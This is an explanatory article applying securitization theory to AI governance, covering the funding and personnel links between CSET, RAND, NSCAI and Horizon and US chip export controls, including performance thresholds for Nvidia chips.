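# Securitization of AI governance research and the national-security framing of AI policy

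## What does it mean to securitize an issue?

AI governance research is work on how states, companies and international bodies should steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. From about 2017, a growing share of it dealt with national security: competition between the United States and China, export controls on advanced chips (rules requiring government permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad), and advice to defence and intelligence institutions. Critics argue that this shift legitimized the militarization of AI and closed off cooperation between rival states. Defenders reply that security institutions were where governments had both the authority and the will to act.

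The critics rely mainly on securitization, a concept from international relations. It is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. (The financial term for bundling loans into tradable assets is unrelated.) Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan developed the concept at Copenhagen's Conflict and Peace Research Institute, so their approach is called the Copenhagen School. Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory* dates the approach's beginnings to a 1989 working paper by Wæver and its full statement to *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde published in 1998. As the Cold War ended, security scholars disagreed about whether their field should cover only military force or also poverty, migration and the environment. Wæver thought that adding topics would broaden the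 meaning of "security" until it covered all of politics, and that nobody had explained what turns a topic into a security problem.

### One sentence, taken apart

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the United States must win. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms the best humans at practically everything.

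*Securitization and Desecuritization* (Wæver, 1995) treats a statement like the first half of the example sentence as an act, though it looks like a description that could be true or false. Wæver borrowed this idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some utterances, such as saying "I do" at a wedding or naming a ship, change the world instead of describing it. Austin separated what the words say, what the speaker does in saying them, and what effect they have on the listener. In the example, the words place superintelligence in the category of national security. In saying them, the speaker claims on the state's behalf what Wæver calls "a special right to use whatever means are necessary". The effect may be a new law, or listeners may ignore the claim.

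In 1995 Wæver limited the people who can securitize an issue to state representatives and elites, speaking from an institutional position. By 1998 he and his co-authors had a longer list, which Baele and Thomson quote: political leaders, bureaucracies, governments, lobbyists and pressure groups. The difference matters for AI because most of the people at issue are researchers and think-tank staff with no power to order anything. Under the longer list, they count as securitizing actors, though they have less chance of success than a president.

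The speaker also has to name an existential threat. Wæver's test was whether losing on this issue would alter the premises of every other issue, leaving the state with nothing left to decide. The claim that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others has that form. The example is less clear about what the threat is. "Superintelligence is a matter of national security" could mean that the technology itself is dangerous, which might be a reason to slow it down. "The United States must win" implies that the danger is someone else getting there first, which is a reason to hurry. A listener who agrees with the first statement can end up committed to the second without intending to.

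The referent object is the thing under threat, which here is the United States. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde allowed for others, including an economy, a religious community, a species or the planetary climate, provided that people recognize its claim to survive. Wæver nevertheless thought that the word "security" always keeps some of its history. Security developed as the field in which states threaten and resist one another, and its underlying pattern is war as Clausewitz described it: challenge, resistance, escalation, and then victory or defeat. People can apply that pattern to issues that don't involve armies. "Must win" therefore follows more easily from "national security" than from "public health" or "industrial policy", where outcomes come in degrees.

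The speaker asks for extraordinary measures, also called emergency measures. The Copenhagen School sorts issues into three conditions. Some lie outside public debate. Others are political, meaning that governments handle them through the usual hearings, budgets, votes and lawsuits. A securitized issue has moved beyond those rules, and the state may take extraordinary measures that people would otherwise refuse to accept. For Covid-19, Baele and Thomson cite the curfews and lockdowns that followed Emmanuel Macron's announcement that France was "at war", and an order of 2 April 2020 by which Donald Trump put the production of medical supplies under the coordination of two cabinet secretaries. For AI, comparable steps might include seizing a laboratory, classifying a whole line of research or using force against a foreign data centre. A reporting requirement that Congress passes after two years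 of debate would not obviously qualify.

A securitizing move is a claim that something threatens survival and needs urgent measures. The issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such", according to the 1998 book quoted in *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016). The audience is whoever must agree for the move to work, which might be the public, a legislature or a handful of officials. Several conditions make agreement more likely, including the speaker's standing and the history that listeners already associate with the threat. Comparisons between AI and the atomic bomb draw on this kind of history.

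Politicians can present an issue as a security threat for years without successfully securitizing it. They have described climate change this way for decades, but Oels (2012), reviewing how different schools judge that case, found no evidence of undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures, so the securitization of climate change had failed by the Copenhagen School's criteria. Loud and frequent talk of national security is likewise poor evidence by itself that anyone has securitized AI.

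### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver disputed the common view that security is a good thing and more of it is better. He argued that security and insecurity are not opposites, because people face a security problem in both and the only difference is whether anyone has a response. He thought it was usually better to aim for a third condition, in which nobody thinks about the matter in security terms at all. Desecuritization means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into ordinary politics.

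Wæver was thinking of Cold War Eastern Europe, where the ruling parties could declare almost any contact with Western society a threat to the system and suppress it on that ground. Western governments that pursued détente in the 1960s and 1970s tried to remove this justification. Willy Brandt's West Germany accepted the existing borders and regimes for the time being, so that the regimes would have less to fear and would allow more trade, travel and argument. Wæver interpreted the fall of the regimes in 1989 as the failure of a speech act. The elites no longer believed in it, and nobody wanted to be the one to issue the call to order. His slogan for the approach was "less security, more politics!"

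He then asked whether environmentalists should want the security label for their cause. He accepted Buzan's point that the word mobilizes people and money as few others can. He also noticed that security establishments, which had less to do after 1989, had begun to welcome the idea. But he collected several warnings against it. Environmental damage is mostly unintentional, whereas security deals with hostile intentions. The label encourages a centralized state response, which suits an invasion better than pollution. It encourages people to think in terms of "us" and "them" and to look abroad for the source of the problem rather than at their own contribution. Security is also a conservative idea, since it means defending whatever exists, whether or not it deserves defending.

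Some of these warnings apply to AI better than others. The point about intention applies poorly to the race with China, since a rival government plainly has intentions, but better to accidents and to systems that escape their developers' control. The point about looking abroad seems the strongest. American companies build many of the most capable models, so an American policy that treats China as the source of the danger may leave a large part of it unexamined. The objection to centralized state control applies less clearly, because some people worried about AI think private developers are not accountable enough to the state.

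In a later paper with Carsten Bagge Laustsen, which Baele and Thomson quote, Wæver restated his preference for desecuritization and gave two reasons for it. Securitization has anti-democratic effects, because it shortens debate and frees the powerful from the usual checks. It also feeds conflict and security dilemmas, in which one state's defensive steps look aggressive to another, which then arms itself too, leaving both worse off. But he said only that desecuritization is better *ceteris paribus*, or other things being equal. Other scholars have built on that qualification. Some argue that a real emergency may call for securitization, and Rita Floyd has proposed moral criteria for when it is right.

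### Lists, licences and budgets

A second group of scholars thinks that describing securitization in terms of a speaker, an audience and an emergency misses most of what happens. Didier Bigo, Jef Huysmans and others, whom colleagues often call the Paris School, study the routine work of police officers, border guards, intelligence analysts and the people who run their databases. Croft, in *European non traditional security theory*, calls their approach insecuritization theory and lists it beside Wæver and Buzan's.

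On this view, as Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka describe it, security professionals form what Pierre Bourdieu called a field, a social space whose members share interests, habits and ways of producing knowledge, and compete for standing. The field tends to expand. Bigo found that European professionals had grouped migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking under one heading, a "security continuum", and handled them all with similar tools. This did not require anyone to announce an emergency. Balzacq showed how the European Union's linked databases drew officials with other jobs into security work and turned some of them into security professionals. Tugba Basaran studied the waiting zones where airports hold would-be immigrants and found that governments had created them through banal laws. If ordinary law can do this, researchers who look only for suspended rules and emergency powers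 will overlook a good deal of securitization.

The AI equivalents include an official adding a type of chip to a control list, a licensing office asking which foreign customer will use it, a defence department opening a budget line for evaluating models, and a laboratory hiring people with security clearances. For a strict Copenhagen reader, none of this counts as securitization, provided that it all happens under existing statutes and in the normal way. For a Paris School reader, these steps are securitization, and a president's speech about winning is a late, highly visible symptom of it. An observer using the Copenhagen test could watch security agencies absorb an entire policy area and still report that nothing exceptional had occurred. The Paris test is so broad that almost anything a security agency touches begins to look securitized, including work that a civilian regulator would have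 done in the same way.

The Paris School also says more about the role of researchers. According to Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, security fields commonly include academics and other experts, whose presence is usually enough to lend scientific legitimacy to what the field produces. Critics say something similar about AI governance research, and the argument does not require any researcher to have said anything alarming.

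### Larger than a nation, or slower than an emergency

If the example were instead "superintelligence threatens humanity, and governments must stop it together", the threat would be the technology, the referent object would be everyone, and there would be no opponent to beat. Buzan and Wæver call this macrosecuritization, which is securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, up to humanity as a whole. They had long concentrated on what they called the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat one another as threats. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) explains that such groups find it easy to cast one another as enemies, while a speaker who appeals to the whole world has trouble finding an audience. The article introduced macrosecuritization to describe what happens above that middle level.

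The referent object of macrosecuritization is larger than a state but need not be all of humanity. "The free world must win" also qualifies, since its referent object is a civilization or an alliance, but it still involves an enemy. In the Cold War, for example, each side claimed to defend a whole way of life. Appeals on behalf of all humanity have a poorer record, and the political scientist Nathan Alexander Sears built a theory to explain why great powers so often let them fail. They are also harder to study. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka object that Buzan and Wæver, in extending the theory above the state, concede that the relevant audiences are very difficult or even impossible to identify, although the theory requires an audience to accept the claim.

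A different rewriting might say that "advanced AI makes serious accidents more likely, so developers should test their models, report failures and keep a margin of safety". This speaker wants action but doesn't name an enemy or declare an emergency. Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) calls this kind of talk riskification. Securitization deals with threats, which are direct causes of harm, while riskification deals with the conditions that make harm possible and, as Gaan restates the distinction, leads to long-term precaution. Aviation safety is a familiar example of riskification. Other scholars had been saying that risk was the new security, because governments now took exceptional measures against merely potential dangers, but Corry thought this blurred two kinds of politics.

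Under Corry's distinction, not every statement of concern about AI counts as securitization. Much writing on AI safety concerns testing standards, incident reports and liability, and treats even catastrophic outcomes as probabilities to reduce. The distinction is not always clear, because a researcher may describe an existential threat, such as AI killing everyone, and still recommend a routine measure such as an audit.

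### Objections and replies

Scholars have criticized the theory most for its account of the audience. It depends on the audience's acceptance, yet Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde said little more than that a threat must gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible. They did not specify how much resonance is enough, or among whom. Stritzel (2007) found the framework vague in places and inconsistent. It treats security both as an utterance that creates a new reality by its own force, which should not need anyone's consent, and as a negotiation between speaker and listeners, in which the utterance has no special force. Wæver has accepted that the term "audience" needs a better definition.

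Later work filled part of this gap. As Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka recount, Mark Salter divided audiences into popular, elite, technocratic and scientific ones, each with its own expectations. Balzacq singled out the enabling audience, whose assent empowers somebody to act. Paul Roe showed why this matters using the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair did not win over the public, but he won the vote in Parliament and the war went ahead. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) offered a typology of audiences to address the same gap. For AI, this means asking whose agreement a given measure needed. Polls may be of little use in explaining a chip rule that a few officials wrote under powers they already held, but very useful in explaining a treaty.

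Critics also objected to the theory's emphasis on speech. Balzacq distinguished an internalist view, in which the word "security" reshapes its own context, from an externalist one, in which context determines who is heard and what the word can achieve. Few scholars in the area now ignore context. The same warning about Chinese AI is received differently after a trade war than before one. Others have extended the theory to images, emotions and, with the Paris School, routine practices. These changes made the theory more realistic but somewhat less precise. Baele and Thomson report complaints that securitization has become a catch-all concept, and that scholars who use it seldom explain how they chose the speeches they analyse. The literature also covers successful securitization more than failed attempts, which makes success look more automatic than it is.

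A blunter objection is that some threats are real. If superintelligence could destroy a country, a theory about how people talk may seem irrelevant or even evasive. The Copenhagen School's answer rests on its view that securitization is "self-referential". E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* explains that an issue becomes an existential threat, in the school's sense, through the act of referring to it as a matter of security. The theory studies that act and leaves open how large the danger is. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking notes, yet governments suspended civil rights and fought wars over terrorism while treating road deaths as a matter for ordinary law. Showing that someone securitized AI therefore does not show that they exaggerated the danger, and even a proven danger does not establish that emergency powers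 are the way to meet it. Deciding whether to support a particular measure still requires evidence about the danger, which the theory does not provide.

The theory is also difficult to apply to rivalry between the United States and China because it assumes a normal politics from which leaders depart and an audience free to say no. Its developers had European democracies in mind. Juha Vuori has argued that it applies to China too, if scholars adapt their ideas of audience and extraordinary politics. American scholars have mostly ignored the theory. Baele and Thomson counted more than seventy articles on securitization in the European journal *Security Dialogue* since 1995, compared with three in *Security Studies* and none in *International Security*, both based in the United States.

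### A field, a move and a measure

Arguments about AI governance often run together three things that can each occur without the others.

A research field can study security questions without securitizing them. An analyst who estimates how many advanced chips Chinese factories can produce is working on national security in the ordinary sense, and may conclude that there is little to worry about. Wæver wrote about security for decades to argue that fewer issues should be treated as security matters. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde use the term "functional actors" for those who strongly influence security decisions without calling for protection on anyone's behalf. A think tank that supplies a government with data on chip smuggling might be one.

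Researchers make a securitizing move when they assert that AI, or a rival's AI, threatens the survival of a nation or of humanity and that the danger calls for urgent measures. Readers can identify the move from what researchers write and say, whether or not anyone in power listens. A report that is mostly about measurement can still contain a paragraph of this kind, usually in the foreword.

Only people with public authority can adopt extraordinary measures on behalf of a state. They may do so for reasons that have nothing to do with researchers, such as pressure from industry, an election or an intelligence briefing. They may also publicly agree with a securitizing move but keep making policy by the usual procedures.

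A critic who holds that AI governance research securitized AI policy is making a causal claim. The critic would need evidence of securitizing moves, an enabling audience that accepted them, and a resulting measure that ordinary politics would not have produced. A count of papers about China shows only that the field studies China. On the Paris School's view, the critic doesn't need to find dramatic moves and can look instead for researchers whose expertise shaped a control list, a licensing rule or a budget. But the critic would still have to show that the researchers' involvement changed the routine.

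## How did AI governance research reach national-security institutions?

The academic field that later supplied some of Washington's AI advisers was small, and its best-known centres were in England. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study risks to human survival. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012, and by 2018 the Oxford institute had an AI governance group. These researchers asked, in general terms, what would happen if one developer or country pulled far ahead of the rest. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* discussed a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in capability large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Philosophers used this idea years before it became common among American officials thinking about China.

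In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that American defence circles noticed immediately. In a sponsored magazine article, the defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank predicted a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Transformer's account is useful because it names people and foundations. But Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also supports several of the organizations the article describes and the journalism centre where its author works. Transformer discloses its own funding and the centre's, and the article criticizes the race story.

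The following year, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in Section 1051 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2019. The commission had to recommend how AI could "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs" of the country, a task that its *Final Report* repeats in the preface. The first large think tank devoted to AI and security opened in January 2019, so its work can't explain why Congress had already treated AI as a national-security issue, though some of its staff may have argued for that in earlier jobs.

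### The commission and its successor

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the fifteen-member National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chair. The members unanimously approved the final report (Datanami, *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress*, 2021), which the commission published on 1 March 2021. Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021) gives its length as 752 pages.

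Some of the report's language fits the definition of a securitizing move fairly well. The commission warned that China was determined to overtake the United States and, in a passage HSToday quoted, that "adversaries are determined to turn AI capabilities against us". Its recommendations were mostly less dramatic. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported that the commission wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. The commission also recommended five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money, a new academy to train technical staff, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. Congress and the agencies could do nearly all of this through budgets and existing law.

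VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* says the commission's members thought the work of selling the report to decision makers was just beginning. Schmidt soon set up the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which could continue that work. *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (SCSP, 2021) dates its launch to 5 October 2021, the month the commission closed. Robert Work joined the board, along with Michèle Flournoy and Nadia Schadlow, who had both held senior security posts. SCSP is a private foundation and a subsidiary of another foundation, the Schmidt Innovation Fund, so the public commission's agenda passed to an organization that its former chairman controlled and funded.

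Yll Bajraktari, who founded SCSP with Schmidt, later told a group of senators that Henry Kissinger had urged the two of them to model SCSP on the Special Studies Project of the late 1950s, which Kissinger and Nelson Rockefeller had led and which helped shape American strategy in the Cold War.

### CSET

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, began with one grant from Open Philanthropy. The funder's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It focuses partly on global catastrophic risks and filed the grant under risks from advanced AI.

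CSET's founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, and was already a member of NSCAI. Open Philanthropy's page lists seven of his first colleagues. Four had held posts in security agencies or the Pentagon, including William Hannas, who had been the chief analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source office. Only one, Helen Toner, is listed with a background in AI governance research. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and then lived in Beijing, studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of the Oxford group. This evidence suggests that much of the movement at CSET was of security professionals into a new research centre, funded by a foundation worried about AI, rather than of AI governance researchers into security institutions.

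Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August. According to an article that CSET carries, the August funding was enough to fund the center through 2025 and brought its total funding above $100 million. Other donors gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a $3 million grant in March 2022 for CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity.

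### RAND, CNAS and the Horizon fellowships

RAND has advised the American military since the 1940s, and government contracts pay for most of its work. Matheny became its president in 2022, and Open Philanthropy began giving it money the next year. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* all state that the money was for him to spend at his discretion. He used it to train people for technology policy, to pay for research on emerging technology and, from October 2023, to start a centre for China studies. The sums are small relative to RAND's total budget, but few presidents of contract-funded institutes have millions of dollars to spend on research that no agency has requested.

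The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which Flournoy co-founded in 2007, is another established defence think tank that took up AI. Paul Scharre, its director of studies, writes on military AI and chip controls. Open Philanthropy paid for outreach about *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report by the former navy secretary Richard Danzig.

The Horizon fellowships supply policy institutions with people rather than papers. Open Philanthropy ran the first version and advertised full-time placements of six or twelve months in executive agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. It lists a host for each of the fifteen fellows in the 2022 group. Ten went to think tanks and other non-governmental bodies, and five went to government, including the office of the Pentagon's policy chief and that of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI legislation. Some fellows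 worked on biosecurity.

The programme then moved to a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose co-founder and senior programme director had both worked at CSET. Placements now last one or two years, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Past hosts include the Commerce and State departments, the military research agency DARPA and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In 2026, base salaries ranged from $78,000 for junior fellows to more than $190,000 for senior ones, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon planned to train and place 35 fellows that year, its largest group yet, according to MisuJob's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*.

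Many fellows stay in policy or public service after the fellowship ends. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, reported that every fellow who had finished by then had done so. Horizon's 2026 advertisement says "a large majority" have.

Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, reports $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from eleven grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave the most, at $11.8 million. Nearly half of the total came through two intermediaries, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on gifts from donors whom the filings don't identify.

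| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Founding, over five years | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.92 million | General support, over three years | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2022 | Technology Policy Fellowship | $2.87 million | First fifteen fellows | Open Philanthropy |
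| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Policy training, research fund | Good Ventures |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | The same, plus China studies and RAND's graduate school | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | Horizon | $11.84 million | Grant from Good Ventures | Grantable |
| 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Policy training, research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
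| 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Open Philanthropy |

These ten payments total about $144 million, and roughly 70 percent of it went to CSET. Most of the money came from one couple's fortune, which explains why journalists began to treat the organizations as a single network.

### Three careers

Matheny is the clearest link between AI governance research at Oxford and the American government. He researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, ran IARPA, sat on NSCAI and founded CSET. He held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, then went to RAND.

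Ben Buchanan came to AI policy from cybersecurity research. His first book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), applied the security dilemma to states' intrusions into one another's computer networks. He directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity until Matheny brought him into the White House to help with AI policy. According to documents that the Washington Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act and used in *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Semafor later called him "one of the key architects" of the restrictions on chip exports to China.

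Tarun Chhabra was a security official long before he was a researcher. CSET's *Tarun Chhabra* lists earlier work as a Pentagon speechwriter, on the National Security Council staff, and on a Brookings Institution project about China's growing influence. He was a senior fellow at CSET before he returned to the council in 2021. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, he "led the development of US policy on export controls" there until 2025. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (2026) shows that by February 2026 he was head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic and a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution. He has since argued, including in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, that the United States must keep its lead over China.

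Chhabra would very likely have treated China as a strategic competitor even if CSET had never existed. Matheny's case is harder to judge, because his interest in catastrophic risk and his career in intelligence overlapped for years.

### From a research question to a policy option

A think tank can't issue rules, so its influence depends on being useful to people who can. An official might wonder, for example, whether China could make advanced chips without foreign equipment. Analysts would first have to turn this into questions they can answer with data, such as which firms make each machine and where Chinese factories buy them. CSET hired people for this kind of work, including a data science director who had served in the Department of Homeland Security and analysts who could read Chinese sources.

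Research also reached officials through briefings. One of CSET's founding goals was to give policy communities written products and briefings "with practical policy options". An official on a deadline can use a page that sets out what the government could restrict, under which law and at what cost to American firms, but not a long paper that ends by calling for more research. This favors conclusions that recommend government action, because an analyst who finds that the government should do nothing has fewer options to present.

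Researchers may then supply policy text. The best-documented case is President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, whose fourth section required developers of the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. Politico reported that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for that section. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter to Matheny in which Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, said the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023. Cruz opposed the order, which he thought would enable censorship, but anyone can check his claim by comparing the order with the recommendations. A match would not show who influenced whom, because RAND staff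 who were already helping the White House that September would naturally have recommended the same things in public.

The last method is to lend the government an expert. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Public money ultimately covered Buchanan's salary, but a nonprofit can pay a fellow's, which gives an understaffed office a specialist at no cost. Either way, someone who knows the research is present when colleagues write the policy.

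### What they published against alarm

Some of this work warned against the race framing that critics accuse the network of spreading. Danzig's *Technology Roulette* argued that technological superiority doesn't guarantee security, because a lead doesn't prevent accidents or the unplanned effects of many systems interacting. Open Philanthropy endorsed that view when it explained the CSET grant. It wrote that security policymakers were "often overly focused on technological superiority", and that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make the worst risks, including arms-race dynamics, much worse. The foundation therefore funded CSET partly to counter this thinking, though it also worried that CSET might attract premature regulation.

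CSET and CNAS staff sometimes wrote in that spirit. Toner and two co-authors argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that Americans were overrating Chinese language models and that domestic regulation would not give China the lead. Scharre wrote "Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China", which appears in the reading list of CNAS's *Biden’s Big Bet to Control AI Diffusion with Paul Scharre* (2025). Neither article rejects competition. Scharre's title implies that American leverage over China is worth keeping, and an official could agree with everything in both articles and still want chip controls.

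### Press investigations, and what they established

Reporters first looked at Schmidt. In 2022 Politico reported that his philanthropic initiative, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid people working in the White House science office. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), a commentary for a privacy group, pointed out that Schmidt was also heavily invested in AI companies.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarizes an October 2023 Politico article about Open Philanthropy. Politico found that the foundation was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation each had one, and another senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics in the article feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term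 dangers and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now. Cruz later made nearly the opposite complaint, that the same circle was pressing for too much regulation to protect established firms.

Both complaints assume that funders' interests explain the advice. Moskovitz was indeed a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had earlier given OpenAI $30 million. Matheny was an early member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, but he left in December 2023, so Cruz's description of him as a current trustee was out of date. The Washington Examiner, which published the documents on Buchanan, cautioned that such ties don't show that donors dictate anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and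 senior White House staff.

There is less evidence about the fellows' effect on policy. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied such controls at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* adds that Senator Jim Banks had a fellow in his office and introduced a bill on chip exports. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill, so any influence on it remains a guess. Horizon says that host offices direct the fellows' work and that it takes no policy positions. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones, and some fellows have published essays against the more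 apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Matheny made the most direct claim of influence at an internal RAND meeting in October 2023, when he said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" as well as the coming executive order. A statement from RAND's president is good evidence that officials received its work, but weaker evidence that the work changed their decision, because leaders speaking to their own staff have reason to emphasize results.

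The evidence that AI governance research shaped the chip controls of October 2022, the first and most important, is mainly about who held which job. Transformer, citing WIRED, traces the key work to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the controls to adherents of "compute governance", the idea of steering AI by controlling access to computing power. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department bureau responsible, gave the more conventional reason that AI would drive future military operations. A defence official could have reached that view from the Pentagon's own planning or from the NSCAI report. The two explanations are compatible, since officials may have acted for military reasons using a method that came from researchers. Historians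 would need the government's internal memos and drafts from before October 2022 to find out how much each contributed.

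## How did chip export controls become AI policy?

The United States has controlled exports of powerful computers since the Cold War. Congress gave these controls a new legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. In October 2022 BIS used this authority to limit how much computing power Chinese organizations could buy. By November 2026 it was also regulating who could rent American-designed chips in Malaysia or Brazil, with an exemption for some kinds of AI.

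### How the controls work

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a public list of goods, software and technology that need a licence for export to some destinations. Since 2022, entry 3A090 on that list has covered advanced AI chips, which it defines by performance. When a company in Shanghai orders data-centre chips that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan, the seller must apply for a licence if the chips meet that definition. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials reviewed most such applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning they would refuse a licence unless the applicant gave them a reason to grant it.

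These chips may never pass through the United States, so BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American licensing to some items made abroad. The rule applies if a manufacturer makes the item with certain American software or technology, or in a plant where a major component was made with them. Nearly every advanced chip factory fits that description, so the rule also covers chips that a Chinese firm designs itself and orders from Taiwan.

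China could respond by making its own chips, but only a few companies, mostly in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, build the most advanced manufacturing tools. One of them, the Dutch firm ASML, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Analysts call such points in a supply chain chokepoints. The 2022 rule restricted tools bound for Chinese factories that make advanced chips. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping those factories, even if they couldn't tell what the chips were for. BIS reasoned that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence industry, had made military customers hard to distinguish from civilian ones.

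### Measuring a chip

In 2022, a chip needed a licence for export to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score, which BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), is the number of trillions of operations the chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. Multiplying by it stops a chip from scoring higher merely by doing more operations on shorter numbers. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits scores 4,800.

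The figures for Nvidia's chips come from the company's published specifications. They exclude sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the advertised speed, because BIS doesn't count it.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Compared with 4,800 | Link speed (GB/s) | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 104% | 600 | Yes | Yes |
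| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 104% | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 330% | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 330% | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 49% | 900 | No | No |

The A100 was 4 percent over the processing limit and exactly on the transfer limit, which suggests that officials set the limits to cover that chip. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, keeping the 16-bit processing speed of the original chips but cutting the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. Slower links hinder training, which spreads one model over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, but engineers can partly compensate with software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

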